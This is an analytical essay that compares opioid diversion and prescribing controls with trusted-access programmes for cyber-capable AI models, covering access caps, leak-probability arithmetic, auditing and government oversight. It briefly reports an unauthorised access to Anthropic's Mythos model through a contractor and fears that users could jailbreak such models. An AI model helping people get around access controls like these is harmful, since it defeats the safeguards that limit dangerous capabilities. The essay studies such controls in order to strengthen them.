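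Kwiatkowski had no authority to handle fentanyl. Maryland barred radiographers from giving narcotics, but he worked in the same room as the drugs, and some of the state's hospitals let radiographers witness the disposal of leftover narcotics. When inspectors later watched staff at Exeter prepare for a procedure, a nurse left the drugs unattended while putting on a lead apron, which the inspectors thought was long enough for someone to switch a syringe. A hospital that counts only the people with permission to open the cabinet will therefore underestimate how many can take the drug.

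### Patients, relatives and friends

Outside hospitals, much diversion happens among people who know each other. In its National Survey on Drug Use and Health, the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration asks people who have misused prescription painkillers where they got the last ones. In 2024, 49.9% named a friend, relative, dealer or stranger, and 43.7% named a healthcare provider, clinic, hospital or pharmacy, according to Filter's *SAMHSA's National Drug Use Survey Continues to Be Weird About Fentanyl*.

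The 43.7% includes people who took more of their own medicine than prescribed. That is misuse, but nobody else received the drug, so it isn't diversion unless they lied to get it. The other large group includes both a sister who shares two tablets and a dealer who sells hundreds. The figures also count people, not tablets, so they don't show each route's share of the diverted supply.

SAMHSA's *2025 NSDUH Annual National Report* (2026) covers civilians aged 12 or older who don't live in institutions, so it excludes prisoners, who are among the people most likely to be affected.

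Even a doctor who checks a patient's history carefully can end up supplying someone in the patient's family who has a drug problem. University of Michigan's *Opioid doctor and pharmacy 'shoppers' may also shop at home* describes a study of 554,000 privately insured patients who received opioids in 2016. One in 200 had a family member who met the usual threshold for doctor shopping, four prescribers and four pharmacies in a year. Lowering the threshold to three of each raised the share of prescriptions that went to such families from 0.6% to 1.9%.

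At the stricter threshold, the researchers estimate that about 1.2 million of the 210 million opioid prescriptions dispensed nationally in 2016 went to people with a relative who was doctor shopping. They don't know how many of those relatives took the tablets, or how many lived with the patient. But the study missed relatives on a different insurance plan and prescriptions that people paid for themselves, so it may have missed many doctor shoppers.

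For 0.7% of children's prescriptions, a family member met the definition of doctor shopping. Most of these relatives were in their early forties, so the researchers believe they were mainly parents. A doctor who prescribes an opioid to a child usually explains safe storage to a parent, who may be the person most likely to take the tablets. The doctor can look up the child in the state database but not the parent, and the researchers think privacy law is unlikely to change to allow this.

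Kao-Ping Chua, the paediatrician who led the study, therefore recommends prescribing fewer opioids. Over-the-counter medicines control some kinds of pain just as well, and a patient who receives only as many tablets as they need has none left over. This approach works even if the doctor doesn't know who else lives with the patient.

Some AI controls apply the same principle by limiting unused access. After OpenAI approves an organisation for reduced refusals, the settings stay off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user then has to turn on a switch, or requests get standard safeguards. A colleague who borrows the account can also turn on the switch, so it does more to prevent accidental use than deliberate sharing.

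### The Mythos Preview leak

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find flaws in software. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and limited access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their systems first.

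A small group in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member was a contractor to Anthropic or worked for one. The group combined that person's access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor, and guessed where the model was located. According to the report, the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published the story later that month. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

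David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. This is plausible, and the calculation below supports it. He also said that China must already have breached the model if a Discord group could, but this is a guess, and the incident provides no evidence for it.

The reported route, however, ran through a contractor on Anthropic's side rather than the thousands of people Lindner mentioned, so stricter checks on the 40 companies would not have closed it. Like Kwiatkowski, the contractor seems to have been close enough to something valuable to reach it without the right permission. A provider that carefully vets its customers also needs to know which of its suppliers can reach the model, and it can't rely on the model's location staying secret.

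The group didn't attack anyone, which is reassuring about that group but doesn't make the leak safe. Anthropic had not chosen to give these people access, and the next group to get in might have different aims.

### How many people can keep a secret

Suppose 4,000 people have authorised access and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The expected number of leaks is 4,000 × 0.001, or four a year. If people leak independently, the chance of a year with no leaks is 0.999^4,000, or about 1.8%.

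| People with access | Expected leaks a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 75 | 0.075 | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 98% |
| 7,500 (100 organisations with 75 each) | 7.5 | over 99.9% |

To keep the yearly chance of a leak below 10%, a provider could admit only about 105 people at this rate. To keep all 4,000, it would need each person's yearly chance of leaking to be below about one in 38,000.

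No one has measured the rate for AI access. The hospitals in Knight's study caught about 0.19% of their nurses each year, so 0.1% is not absurdly high for people in a trusted job. But a nurse with an addiction has a strong personal reason to steal opioids, while a security tester may have little reason to share an account, so the rate for AI access might be lower. Carelessness could raise it, since people can leave a login on a shared computer without meaning to share it.

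The 1.8% chance of a year without leaks assumes that leaks are independent. If they tend to come in groups of four because of a common cause, such as one badly secured vendor, then four expected leaks amount to one expected incident, and the chance of a year without leaks would be about 37%. The average number of leaks would be the same, but a few quiet years would be a poorer guide to future leaks.

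A provider can also reduce the harm from leaks it fails to prevent by closing them quickly. Four leaks that each stay open for 14 days give outsiders 56 days of access. If the provider closes each one within a day, the total falls to at most four days. A provider can cut off an account at any time, while a stolen vial of fentanyl can't be recovered once somebody has used it. However, the provider can't take back answers the account has already received.

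### Limits on users and resale

In the more powerful tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic now limits each organisation to 75 approved users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. Only members of the team named in the application qualify. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses the programme's access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

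At the illustrative rate, a full team of 75 would have a 7.2% chance of a leak each year, and a team of 25 would have a 2.5% chance. But the caps apply to each organisation, so they don't limit the total number of people with access, which depends just as much on how many organisations Anthropic approves. If it approved 100 organisations with 75 users each, 7,500 people would have access, compared with 4,000 in the earlier example.

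A cap probably also helps indirectly. Fan and colleagues found that hospitals often fail to remove cabinet access for staff who have moved on. An administrator with only 75 places has a reason to remove a departed tester, to make room for a new one. But a firm short of places might also let two testers share a login, which would hide the real number of users and make it harder to tell who sent a request.

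Defense Access, the lowest tier, has no default cap. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval covers every user in the organisation, including people who do no security work. This tier permits less dangerous work, so a leak should do less harm, but a large company could also most easily end up with thousands of authorised people at this tier. Anthropic advises companies with several tiers to give each employee only the access their work requires and to give most employees none. Companies on its Enterprise plan can do this by assigning roles.

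Background checks, which Anthropic requires for staff in the two higher tiers, address how likely each person is to leak. Kwiatkowski's history suggests that they can easily miss relevant misconduct. A criminal records check would probably have found his 2005 conviction for driving while intoxicated, but it wouldn't have found the suspected thefts in Michigan and Pittsburgh or the fentanyl incident in Arizona, where the hospital chose not to press charges. A security firm would learn more by asking a tester's former employers whether they had ever withdrawn the person's access, and why. Those employers would need to feel able to answer honestly (see "Shared records of who has asked for what").

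Both companies also restrict what approved customers can supply to others. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is for internal use only. Customers may not resell access, pass other people's requests through their accounts, or build the access into a product for outsiders. OpenAI directs companies that want to serve their own customers to a separate partner programme. Anthropic's approval also covers only internal use at first, and a company needs separate approval for each service or product it offers to clients. If a company relies on outside testers, the testing firm has to apply for itself and can't work under the client's approval.

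Anthropic treats the possible services differently according to how much control the client gets:

| Type of service | What the client can do | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receives finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model | Accepts applications |
| Constrained product for defensive work | Uses a tool built on the model, but can't direct the model or see its raw output | Accepts applications, and requires data retention |
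| Unconstrained product | Can, for example, prompt the model directly | Not yet available |

A managed service resembles an injection that a nurse gives in hospital. The patient gets the benefit of the drug but never holds the vial, so the hospital only has to trust its own staff. An unconstrained product is more like a bottle of tablets that the patient takes home. The comparison isn't exact, because a managed service can still give the client something worth passing on. For example, a penetration test report may contain working attack code, and the client can forward it to anyone.

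Requiring separate approval should get honest companies to think about who will use the model before they add it to a product. It also gives the provider a clear reason to remove a company that adds the model without permission. A dishonest company won't apply, so the provider has to find it by its traffic. Resale on the scale of the proxy networks that Anthropic has exposed leaves plenty of evidence there, but a tester who lets one friend use an account once a week leaves very little, much like a patient who gives two tablets to a relative.

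## Gatekeepers who approve too much

Some prescribers approve nearly every request, because they are careless or because each approval earns them money, so people seeking drugs don't need to deceive them. Even a few such prescribers can supply a great many tablets, since a small number of prescribers account for a very large share of all opioids prescribed.

### The top 1% of prescribers

*Opioid prescribing patterns among medical providers in the United States, 2003-17* (Kiang, Humphreys and colleagues, 2020) measured that share in the records of a private insurer that covered more than 60 million people over the period. In an average year, about 670,000 doctors, dentists and other providers wrote 8.9 million opioid prescriptions for its members. The researchers converted each prescription to the equivalent milligrams of morphine, ranked the providers by their yearly totals and divided them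 into 100 equal groups.

In 2017, the top 1% of providers prescribed 49% of all opioids by dose and wrote 27% of opioid prescriptions. They prescribed an average of 748,000 milligrams each, nearly 1,000 times as much as a provider in the middle group. Opioid prescribing was more concentrated than prescribing of benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives, for which the top 1% of prescribers accounted for 27% of doses. Some concentration is normal for any drug that specialists use heavily. Between 54% and 73% of the top opioid prescribers had been in the top group the year before.

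A high total doesn't prove that a doctor prescribes badly. A pain specialist could easily have 41 patients taking 50 milligrams a day, who would together use 748,000 milligrams in a year. Anaesthetists and specialists in pain and rehabilitation made up 28% of the top group but only about 2% of all providers. But fewer than 20% of the patients who received the most opioids had any cancer diagnosis, so cancer care explains only part of the concentration. The insurer's records weren't enough to determine which prescriptions were appropriate.

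Kiang and colleagues conclude that efforts to change prescribing should focus on the top 1% of providers and their patients. Most other providers already prescribe low doses for short periods, so extra rules for them would mainly obstruct good care. But they oppose a fixed limit, and they describe a pharmacy chain that didn't use one. From nearly a million prescribers, the chain identified 42 who prescribed extreme volumes of opioids and had many patients who paid cash, and asked them to justify their prescribing. Six gave medically sound reasons. The chain stopped filling prescriptions from the other 36, some of whom had not replied.

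An AI provider could likewise rank the organisations in its trusted access programme by the number of high-risk answers they receive, and ask the top few to explain why they receive so many. Large penetration-testing firms would rank high for good reasons, as pain specialists do, so the provider should use the ranking only to choose whom to ask.

### How a pill mill makes money

A pill mill is a clinic that supplies opioids to almost anyone who pays, with little or no examination. *Regulating quasi-legal markets* (Mizushima, Powell and colleagues, 2025) describes the business using journalists' and ethnographers' accounts. A pill mill makes most of its money from selling tablets rather than writing prescriptions, so many have a pharmacy on site. Others send patients to a small local pharmacy that the doctor partly owns or that pays the doctor for referrals. Both arrangements defeat the pharmacist's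 corresponding responsibility to question a bad prescription, because the pharmacist shares the proceeds.

Pill mills tried to look like ordinary clinics. One large clinic prescribed a month's supply at a time and booked appointments at least 28 days apart. Patients who ran out early, or who wanted more tablets to sell, went to a second clinic. They avoided the big pharmacy chains. Doctors can reasonably disagree about how to treat pain, so investigators struggled to show that a clinic was breaking the law.

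Between 2005 and 2016, eleven states passed pain management clinic laws that gave regulators more power. Eight require a licensed physician to own the clinic, and seven prohibit people with felony convictions from owning one. Nine allow regular inspections, and ten require a physical examination before long-term treatment. Five restrict the sale of opioids on the premises, which is the source of the profit.

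### What the clinic laws changed

Mizushima and colleagues studied the nine states that adopted such laws between 2010 and 2018. They used DEA data on opioid shipments to each type of business, prescription claims from Medicare (the public insurance scheme for older and some disabled Americans), and death certificates.

Opioid use was changing everywhere in those years, so a simple comparison of each state before and after its law would mislead. The researchers first used states and periods without a law to predict what would have happened anyway:

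expected outcome = the state's usual level + the general change at that time + the effect of other measured factors

The other factors included must-access rules and the age of the population. The estimated effect of the law is the actual outcome minus the expected one, averaged over the period after it took effect. Suppose a state usually receives 20 more units of opioids per person than its neighbours, and the neighbours' figure falls to 70. The state's expected figure is then 90, so if it receives 75, the estimated effect is −15.

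| Outcome | Estimated change | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Opioids shipped to practitioners | −74% | Yes |
| Opioids shipped to local pharmacies | −29% | Weakly |
| Opioids shipped to chain pharmacies | −4% | No |
| Medicare patients with any opioid prescription | −2% | Yes |
| Overlapping prescriptions | −20% | Yes |
| Visits billed as a patient's first with a doctor | −14% | Yes |
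| Opioid prescribers per patient | −3% | Yes |
| Deaths involving prescription opioids | −21.5% | Yes |
| All opioid deaths | −19% | No |

The 74% fall in shipments to practitioners is an imprecise estimate, with a published margin of error of about 23% to 91%. These shipments also started from a small base, so they fell by only about 4 milligrams of morphine equivalent per resident, compared with about 41 milligrams for shipments to local pharmacies.

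The contrast between types of pharmacy is stronger evidence than any single figure. Shipments fell at the kinds of business that pill mills used, whereas new prescribing guidelines or general caution would have reduced sales at chain pharmacies too. The results also mostly hold without Florida, which took other action against pill mills at the same time.

Doctor shopping fell even though the laws restricted clinics and not patients. This fits the fact that when a person keeps asking, one lenient gatekeeper among ten largely determines whether they succeed. The fall in first visits is especially informative because billing records include visits where the doctor refused to prescribe, which pharmacy records leave out.

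The estimate for prescription-opioid deaths is also imprecise, ranging from roughly 1% to 42%. For deaths involving illicit opioids, the estimate depends on the comparison states. All nine states lie east of the Mississippi, where illicit fentanyl spread differently, so the researchers compared them only with other eastern states and found a fall of about 16%. When they added western states, they found a rise of about 10%. Neither result is distinguishable from zero. An earlier study did find that the laws increased deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids (see "Where refused people go instead").

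The laws seem to have worked at first by changing how clinics behaved, since clinic numbers fell only gradually and the evidence for closures is weak. They are also expensive because they require inspections.

### Suspicious orders

Wholesale distributors know how much each pharmacy and clinic buys. Federal regulations therefore require them to run a system that detects suspicious orders of controlled drugs and to report those orders to the DEA. Suspicious orders include those that are unusual in size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern (21 CFR 1301.74). In *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the DEA's view that a distributor must also hold back a suspicious order unless it investigates and resolves the suspicion.

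A distributor loses a sale whenever it stops an order, so its duty to stop suspicious orders conflicts with its short-term interest. An outside body needs the same data to check whether the distributor is fulfilling that duty. The DEA collects shipment records, but the detailed version that Mizushima and colleagues used became public only through lawsuits over the opioid crisis.

An AI provider is in the distributor's position when a partner company builds a security product on its model. The provider may never learn who the end users are, but it can see the volume and type of requests from each partner. High volume alone would be a poor warning sign, because one honest tester running automated agents can send thousands of requests a day. A sudden departure from the partner's usual requests, or from those of similar firms, would be more useful.

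### Done Global

Done Global, a California telehealth company, sold subscriptions that gave members access to stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Its founder, Ruthia He, wanted investors to value it at more than a billion dollars. According to the IRS's sentencing announcement, *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026), the company capped first visits at half the usual length, pressed clinicians to prescribe even when they didn't believe the patient had ADHD, and dismissed or declined to hire clinicians who wouldn't comply.

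Refills needed even less judgement. The software generated a message that a patient wanted more, and a clinician signed the prescription. Newsome's *ADHD Undone* points out that Done paid clinicians per refill, not per visit. Those who signed a prescription every 30 seconds could earn up to $60,000 a month. Some patients went years without seeing anyone, and refills continued for some who had been in involuntary psychiatric care or had died. David Brody, the clinical president, prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 people without examining any of them or opening any of their records.

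Three mothers testified that they had begged Done to stop prescribing to their children. National pharmacy chains began to block the company's prescriptions, so Ruthia He set up a second company, Mindful Mental Wellness, to get around the blocks. The chains' check was independent of Done, but it relied on company names, and a new name was easy to get.

In November 2025, a federal court convicted Ruthia He and Brody of conspiring to distribute controlled substances, among other crimes. In July 2026, it sentenced Ruthia He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each of them $1 million. By then the scheme had distributed more than 37 million pills. A grand jury had also indicted the company and a Florida medical practice, according to the IRS's *Digital health company and medical practice indicted in $100m Adderall distribution scheme* (2025). Maxwell's *SF Telehealth CEO Gets Six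 Years In Prison, $1 Million Fine* (2026) reports that Brody told the judge at the sentencing, "I relied too heavily on my own judgment."

After the convictions, Semuels (2026) found in *The Rise of Telehealth 'Pill Mills'* that websites prescribing drugs without much medical oversight were still flourishing, though many of the drugs they sell are not controlled substances.

Approving a security firm once and then leaving the firm's access to an AI system on indefinitely is like an automatic refill, because nobody checks whether the firm has changed its business, owners or staff. A renewal that requires only a click would add little scrutiny.

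### Who checks an AI gatekeeper

A company that runs a trusted access programme judges the risk, chooses the customers and earns the revenue. In medicine, different people have these roles unless something has gone wrong.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described the concern in June 2026. Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. AI companies decide which firms get access, and those firms might find flaws and build products that their rivals can't. Selective access also lets Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both considering a stock market listing, earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

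OpenAI's reply, in the rules of its Daybreak programme, is that "a commercial agreement or purchase alone does not guarantee access". This doesn't rule out a quicker or more lenient review for a large customer, and one of OpenAI's criteria, whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, is vague enough to justify many different decisions. Individual applicants also need a paid plan, and Anthropic likewise excludes users of its free plan.

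Anthropic has mostly responded by admitting more people. When it released Fable 5, its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that its safeguards might divert some legitimate security work. In August, the company put Mythos 5 into its Claude Security product, promised to bring it to partners' tools and announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The three-tier programme followed in October, and its published evidence requirements leave less room for favouritism than private lobbying did. But Anthropic still decides who meets them, and some security companies that need its approval may compete with Claude Security.

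The kingmaker concern is mainly about firms that are wrongly kept out, but the same discretion could let the wrong ones in. AI companies probably wouldn't do this for the reason pill mills do. A pill mill profits most from its most dangerous patients, while an AI company earns little from a single attacker and could lose a great deal if investigators traced a serious attack to its model. An AI company is more likely to rush an approval for a big client's new subsidiary, or to hesitate to cut off a partner that brings in millions. Companies could reduce this risk by keeping sales staff away from approval decisions and by never paying reviewers according to how many applicants they admit.

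### Outside checks

The US government has overruled Anthropic's choice of customers once. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic blocked all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the government told it to suspend access for foreign nationals, including those it employed. According to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned officials that users could jailbreak the models. Officials also reportedly feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

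Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were to regain access, but that it was unclear which ones. Earlier that month, Anthropic had extended its restricted programme to more than 200 companies and governments. The episode shows that an outside authority can stop access quickly. But because there were no published criteria, a firm that lost access had no standard to meet.

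The government now has a more regular role through its joint reviews of applicants for Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest tier. These reviews are the closest AI counterpart to DEA registration, but Anthropic describes them only for that tier, which probably has the fewest customers.

A broader check may come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering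 whether to make it binding.

In December, the companies accepted several deadlines. Each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

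The White House says the auditors' task is "to monitor model safety". The controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These published aims concern how models behave and don't mention who gets to use them, so a company could pass its audit while approving customers carelessly. Each company will also hire its own auditor, whereas the clinic laws gave inspections to the state.

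### Auditing access approvals

Utah has a more definite schedule for checking an automated gatekeeper. In October 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

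If 1% of the system's decisions are wrong and the physician notices every error, the chance that the first 100 contain no errors is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so a clean first stage would be weak evidence. The chance that all 500 are clean is only 0.7%. As a rule of thumb, if a reviewer finds no errors in n decisions, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, which is 3% after 100 decisions and 0.6% after 500. An error rate of 0.6% might be tolerable for acne cream but would be worrying for access to a model that writes attack code.

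A trusted access programme could adopt the same stages. An outside reviewer would confirm the first 100 approvals in a new tier before access began, review the next 400 afterwards and then take samples. A small, dangerous tier might never reach 100 customers, in which case the reviewer would confirm every one. The auditor would need to measure several things:

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
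| Approvals that a second reviewer would have refused | Give the same file to an outsider who doesn't know the first decision or the applicant's spending |
| False or outdated evidence | Check certificates, registrations and references again at their source |
| Use outside the stated purpose | Compare a sample of the customer's requests with its application and contracts |
| Favouritism | Compare approval rates for applicants with similar evidence but different commercial value |
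| Slow withdrawal | Count the days between the first warning sign and the end of access |

The physician in Utah can often judge a prescription from the patient's file, but an access approval can look sound in the records and still turn out badly. The auditor therefore has to review how the customer later used the access as well as the original decision. Reviewing that use could expose the customer's confidential work, so the auditor would need strict limits on what it kept and reported.

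Random samples also find rare mistakes slowly. If five approvals in 1,000 are bad, a random sample of 100 will contain 0.5 bad approvals on average. If four of the five went to customers who are among the 100 heaviest users of high-risk capabilities, an auditor who checks those 100 customers will find all four. Kiang and colleagues found that opioid prescribing was concentrated, which suggests starting with the heaviest users. The auditor should keep a random sample too, because a patient attacker would stay out of the top 100.

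Auditors could also submit applications from invented firms, much as researchers in Uganda sent test buyers to pharmacies. The company would have to agree to this in advance, without knowing when the applications would come or what they would claim. If it approved none of thirty false applications, its true approval rate for such applications could still be as high as about 10%, so one round of testing wouldn't be enough to show that its screening is strict.

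## Shared records of who has asked for what

A doctor who sells prescriptions will write one regardless of the patient's history, but an honest doctor would often refuse a doctor shopper if they knew about the other prescribers. Prescription drug monitoring programmes (PDMPs) are meant to give doctors that information. American states introduced and strengthened these programmes at different times, so economists have been able to measure the effect of a shared record and how much that effect depends on whether anyone is required to read it.

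### How a monitoring programme works

When a pharmacy dispenses a controlled drug, it reports the sale to a state database. The report identifies the patient, prescriber and pharmacy, and gives the drug, quantity, date and number of days the supply should last. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) explains that the earliest programmes used carbon copies and mainly served police investigations. States later moved the records online and shortened the reporting interval, for example from a week to a day. Under weekly reporting, a patient who sees a new doctor every day could visit as many as seven before the first sale appears.

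State law determines who may search the records. Some states let any prescriber search for a patient, some allowed searches only for existing patients, and some prohibited doctors from searching at all. Access and data generally stopped at the state border. Several states now let a doctor delegate the search to an assistant.

The prescriber sees a list of the patient's past prescriptions. The prescriber may feel reassured if one doctor wrote them all. Prescriptions from many doctors, or for an unusually large quantity, may lead to a refusal. No national rule defines what triggers an alert. Some programmes search for suspicious patterns and send reports to the doctors and pharmacists involved, but other states made such reports illegal. A programme that sends reports has to choose a threshold for what counts as suspicious, and research on doctor shopping shows that a small change in the threshold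 can multiply the number of suspects.

Few doctors checked prescription databases when they didn't have to. In the first year of Florida's voluntary programme, fewer than one in ten physicians created a login. Rhode Island officials estimated that prescribers used the state's database for only 10% of prescriptions two years after gaining access to it. Doctors complained about the paperwork and said that a bare list of prescriptions was hard to interpret.

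Must-access rules quickly increased the use of prescription databases. New York's rule raised the number of daily searches from under 400 to more than 40,000. Carey said in Health Data Management's *Prescription databases can play a role in reducing opioid abuse* that the share of Kentucky's controlled-drug prescribers with a login rose from about a third to more than 95%.

### What happened when doctors had to look

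Buchmueller and Carey studied both kinds of programme using data on a random 5% of people with Medicare drug coverage, about 950,000 in each half-year from 2007 to 2013. They compared states with and without each kind of law over time, much as Mizushima and colleagues later did for pain clinic laws. During the study period, seventeen states introduced a voluntary PDMP and ten introduced a must-access rule. Joshi and colleagues count only two states with a must-access rule in 2013, presumably because they leave out narrower laws.

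Voluntary programmes had no detectable benefit. The only two estimates distinguishable from zero were increases in the share of patients using five or more pharmacies and in the share making many visits to doctors they had not seen before. Assuming that each programme started six months later, to give its database time to fill, made little difference to the results.

Must-access rules did better:

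| Outcome in a half-year | Change under a must-access rule | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollees taking any opioid | −2.4% | Yes |
| Opioid patients with overlapping prescriptions for the same drug | −6% | Yes |
| Opioid patients with more than seven months' supply | −5% | Weakly |
| Opioid patients averaging over 120 milligrams of morphine equivalent a day | About zero | No |
| Opioid patients with five or more prescribers | −8% | Yes |
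| Opioid patients with five or more pharmacies | −16% | Yes |
| Opioid patients with four or more first visits to a doctor | −14% | Yes |

These are relative changes in rare behaviour. About 2.3% of opioid patients had five or more prescribers in a half-year, so an 8% fall means roughly 18 fewer people in every 10,000. About half a percent used five or more pharmacies, and that number fell by about eight people in 10,000. The effects were larger among patients who had previously met the study's definition of doctor shopping. Their use of five or more pharmacies fell by a quarter, and their rate of frequent first visits fell by 37%.

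First visits fell, which suggests that some people stopped trying. Unsuccessful visits are counted too, so someone who kept searching for a lenient doctor under the new rules would have had more first visits. Buchmueller and Carey estimate that must-access rules in every state would save Medicare $174 million every six months on these visits alone.

The rules had no measurable effect on the share of patients with very high doses. A shared record does little to stop a patient who has one doctor who prescribes freely, and a third of the patients with more than seven months' supply had only one prescriber. The study also found no significant fall in opioid poisonings (see "Where refused people go instead").

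Several checks support the view that the laws caused the changes. The researchers found no similar effect on statins or antidepressants, which people have no reason to shop for, and no single state drove the results. Pharmacy shopping may have begun to fall slightly before the laws took effect, perhaps because doctors were preparing for them, so the 16% figure is less certain than the other results. *Mandatory Access Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Prescription Drug Abuse*, by Dave, Grecu and Saffer, used a different outcome, admissions to addiction treatment, and also found no substantial effect from simply having a database.

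### Suspicion and state borders

The ten must-access laws differed in when doctors had to check the shared records. Kentucky, New York, New Mexico, Tennessee and West Virginia required a check in every care setting, whether or not the doctor was suspicious. Delaware, Nevada and Ohio required one only if the doctor had reason to think the patient wanted the drug for something other than treatment. Louisiana's law covered only pain clinics, and Oklahoma's covered only methadone.

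The broad laws reduced excessive quantities most, followed by the suspicion-based laws, although the differences between them were not always statistically clear. There was no such ranking for doctor and pharmacy shopping, where even the narrow laws had an effect. Ukert and Polsky (2023) found that among privately insured patients of working age, only the broadest laws reduced prescribing after an emergency visit.

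A suspicion-based duty is weak because it relies on the judgement that the database is supposed to correct. If the emergency clinicians described earlier had checked only the patients they suspected, they would have missed 37% of those whose records met the definition of drug-seeking.

State borders left another gap. To look for people crossing them, Buchmueller and Carey calculated, for each patient,

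excess = (share of opioid prescriptions from out-of-state prescribers) − (share of other prescriptions from out-of-state prescribers)

Subtracting the second share allows for patients who live near a border or spend the winter elsewhere. A patient who gets 30% of their opioids but only 5% of their other medicines from another state has an excess of 25 percentage points. Must-access rules raised the average excess by about a third of a standard deviation, but this evidence is only suggestive because the result is significant only at the 10% level. Avilova (2018) proposes that patients crossing state lines are one reason studies of PDMPs disagree. If a state's law pushes patients into a neighbouring state that researchers use for comparison, the estimates for both states can be distorted.

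### Information or inconvenience

A must-access rule gives the doctor information, but it also adds a chore to every opioid prescription. Prescribing could fall because doctors learn which patients are doctor shopping, or because they would rather avoid the search. An AI company needs to know which reason applies, because software can look up a record without taking up anyone's time.

Kentucky's 2012 law provides the best evidence. *How Well Do Doctors Know Their Patients?* (Buchmueller, Carey and Meille, 2019) compared Kentucky's prescribers with those in neighbouring Indiana, using every opioid prescription filled in the two states. As many as 40% of low-volume prescribers stopped prescribing opioids. (The abstract of a later manuscript gives no figure, only "a significant share".) Other prescribers treated about 16% fewer patients with opioids.

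Doctors were especially likely to stop prescribing opioids to patients whose histories showed several providers. But they also prescribed less to patients with no sign of doctor shopping, including people who needed an opioid once for acute pain. Those patients' records seem unlikely to have contained anything that justified a refusal.

Patients who have not recently taken opioids help separate the effect of the information in the records from the effect of the work of checking them. Their records are empty, so a search gives the doctor no reason to refuse, but it takes the same work as for anyone else. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2024), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, found that Kentucky's law requiring checks reduced prescribing to these patients too. They call the burden of the checks a "hassle cost". An earlier version, *How Do Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs Reduce Opioid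 Prescribing?*, concluded that information clearly affected prescribing but that hassle explained most of the decline.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 9,000 patients have empty records and 1,000 have suspicious ones. After the law, prescriptions fall by 8% among patients with empty records and by 20% among those with suspicious ones. If hassle accounts for 8 points in both groups, information accounts for the remaining 12 points among patients with suspicious records.

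| | Patients | Fewer patients treated because of hassle | Fewer treated because of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty record | 9,000 | 720 | 0 |
| Suspicious record | 1,000 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 120 |

Information has the bigger effect on any one suspicious patient, but hassle causes 87% of the total fall because it affects everybody.

The comparison may understate the effect of hassle, because an empty record is also information and may reassure a doctor who would otherwise have refused. Doctors may also have prescribed less because they feared that the state was watching them, which is neither hassle nor information about the patient. Kentucky also introduced pain clinic regulations at around the same time, so some of the change may not have come from the database.

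According to Alpert and colleagues, the hassle of searching the records discouraged some prescribing but didn't stop doctors from prescribing to the patients who stood to benefit most. A doctor might skip an opioid for a sprained ankle to avoid a five-minute search, but would be unlikely to do so for a broken hip. Inconvenience is a cruder filter than a record, but perhaps still a useful one, and it may have prevented some unnecessary prescriptions that nobody would have called diversion.

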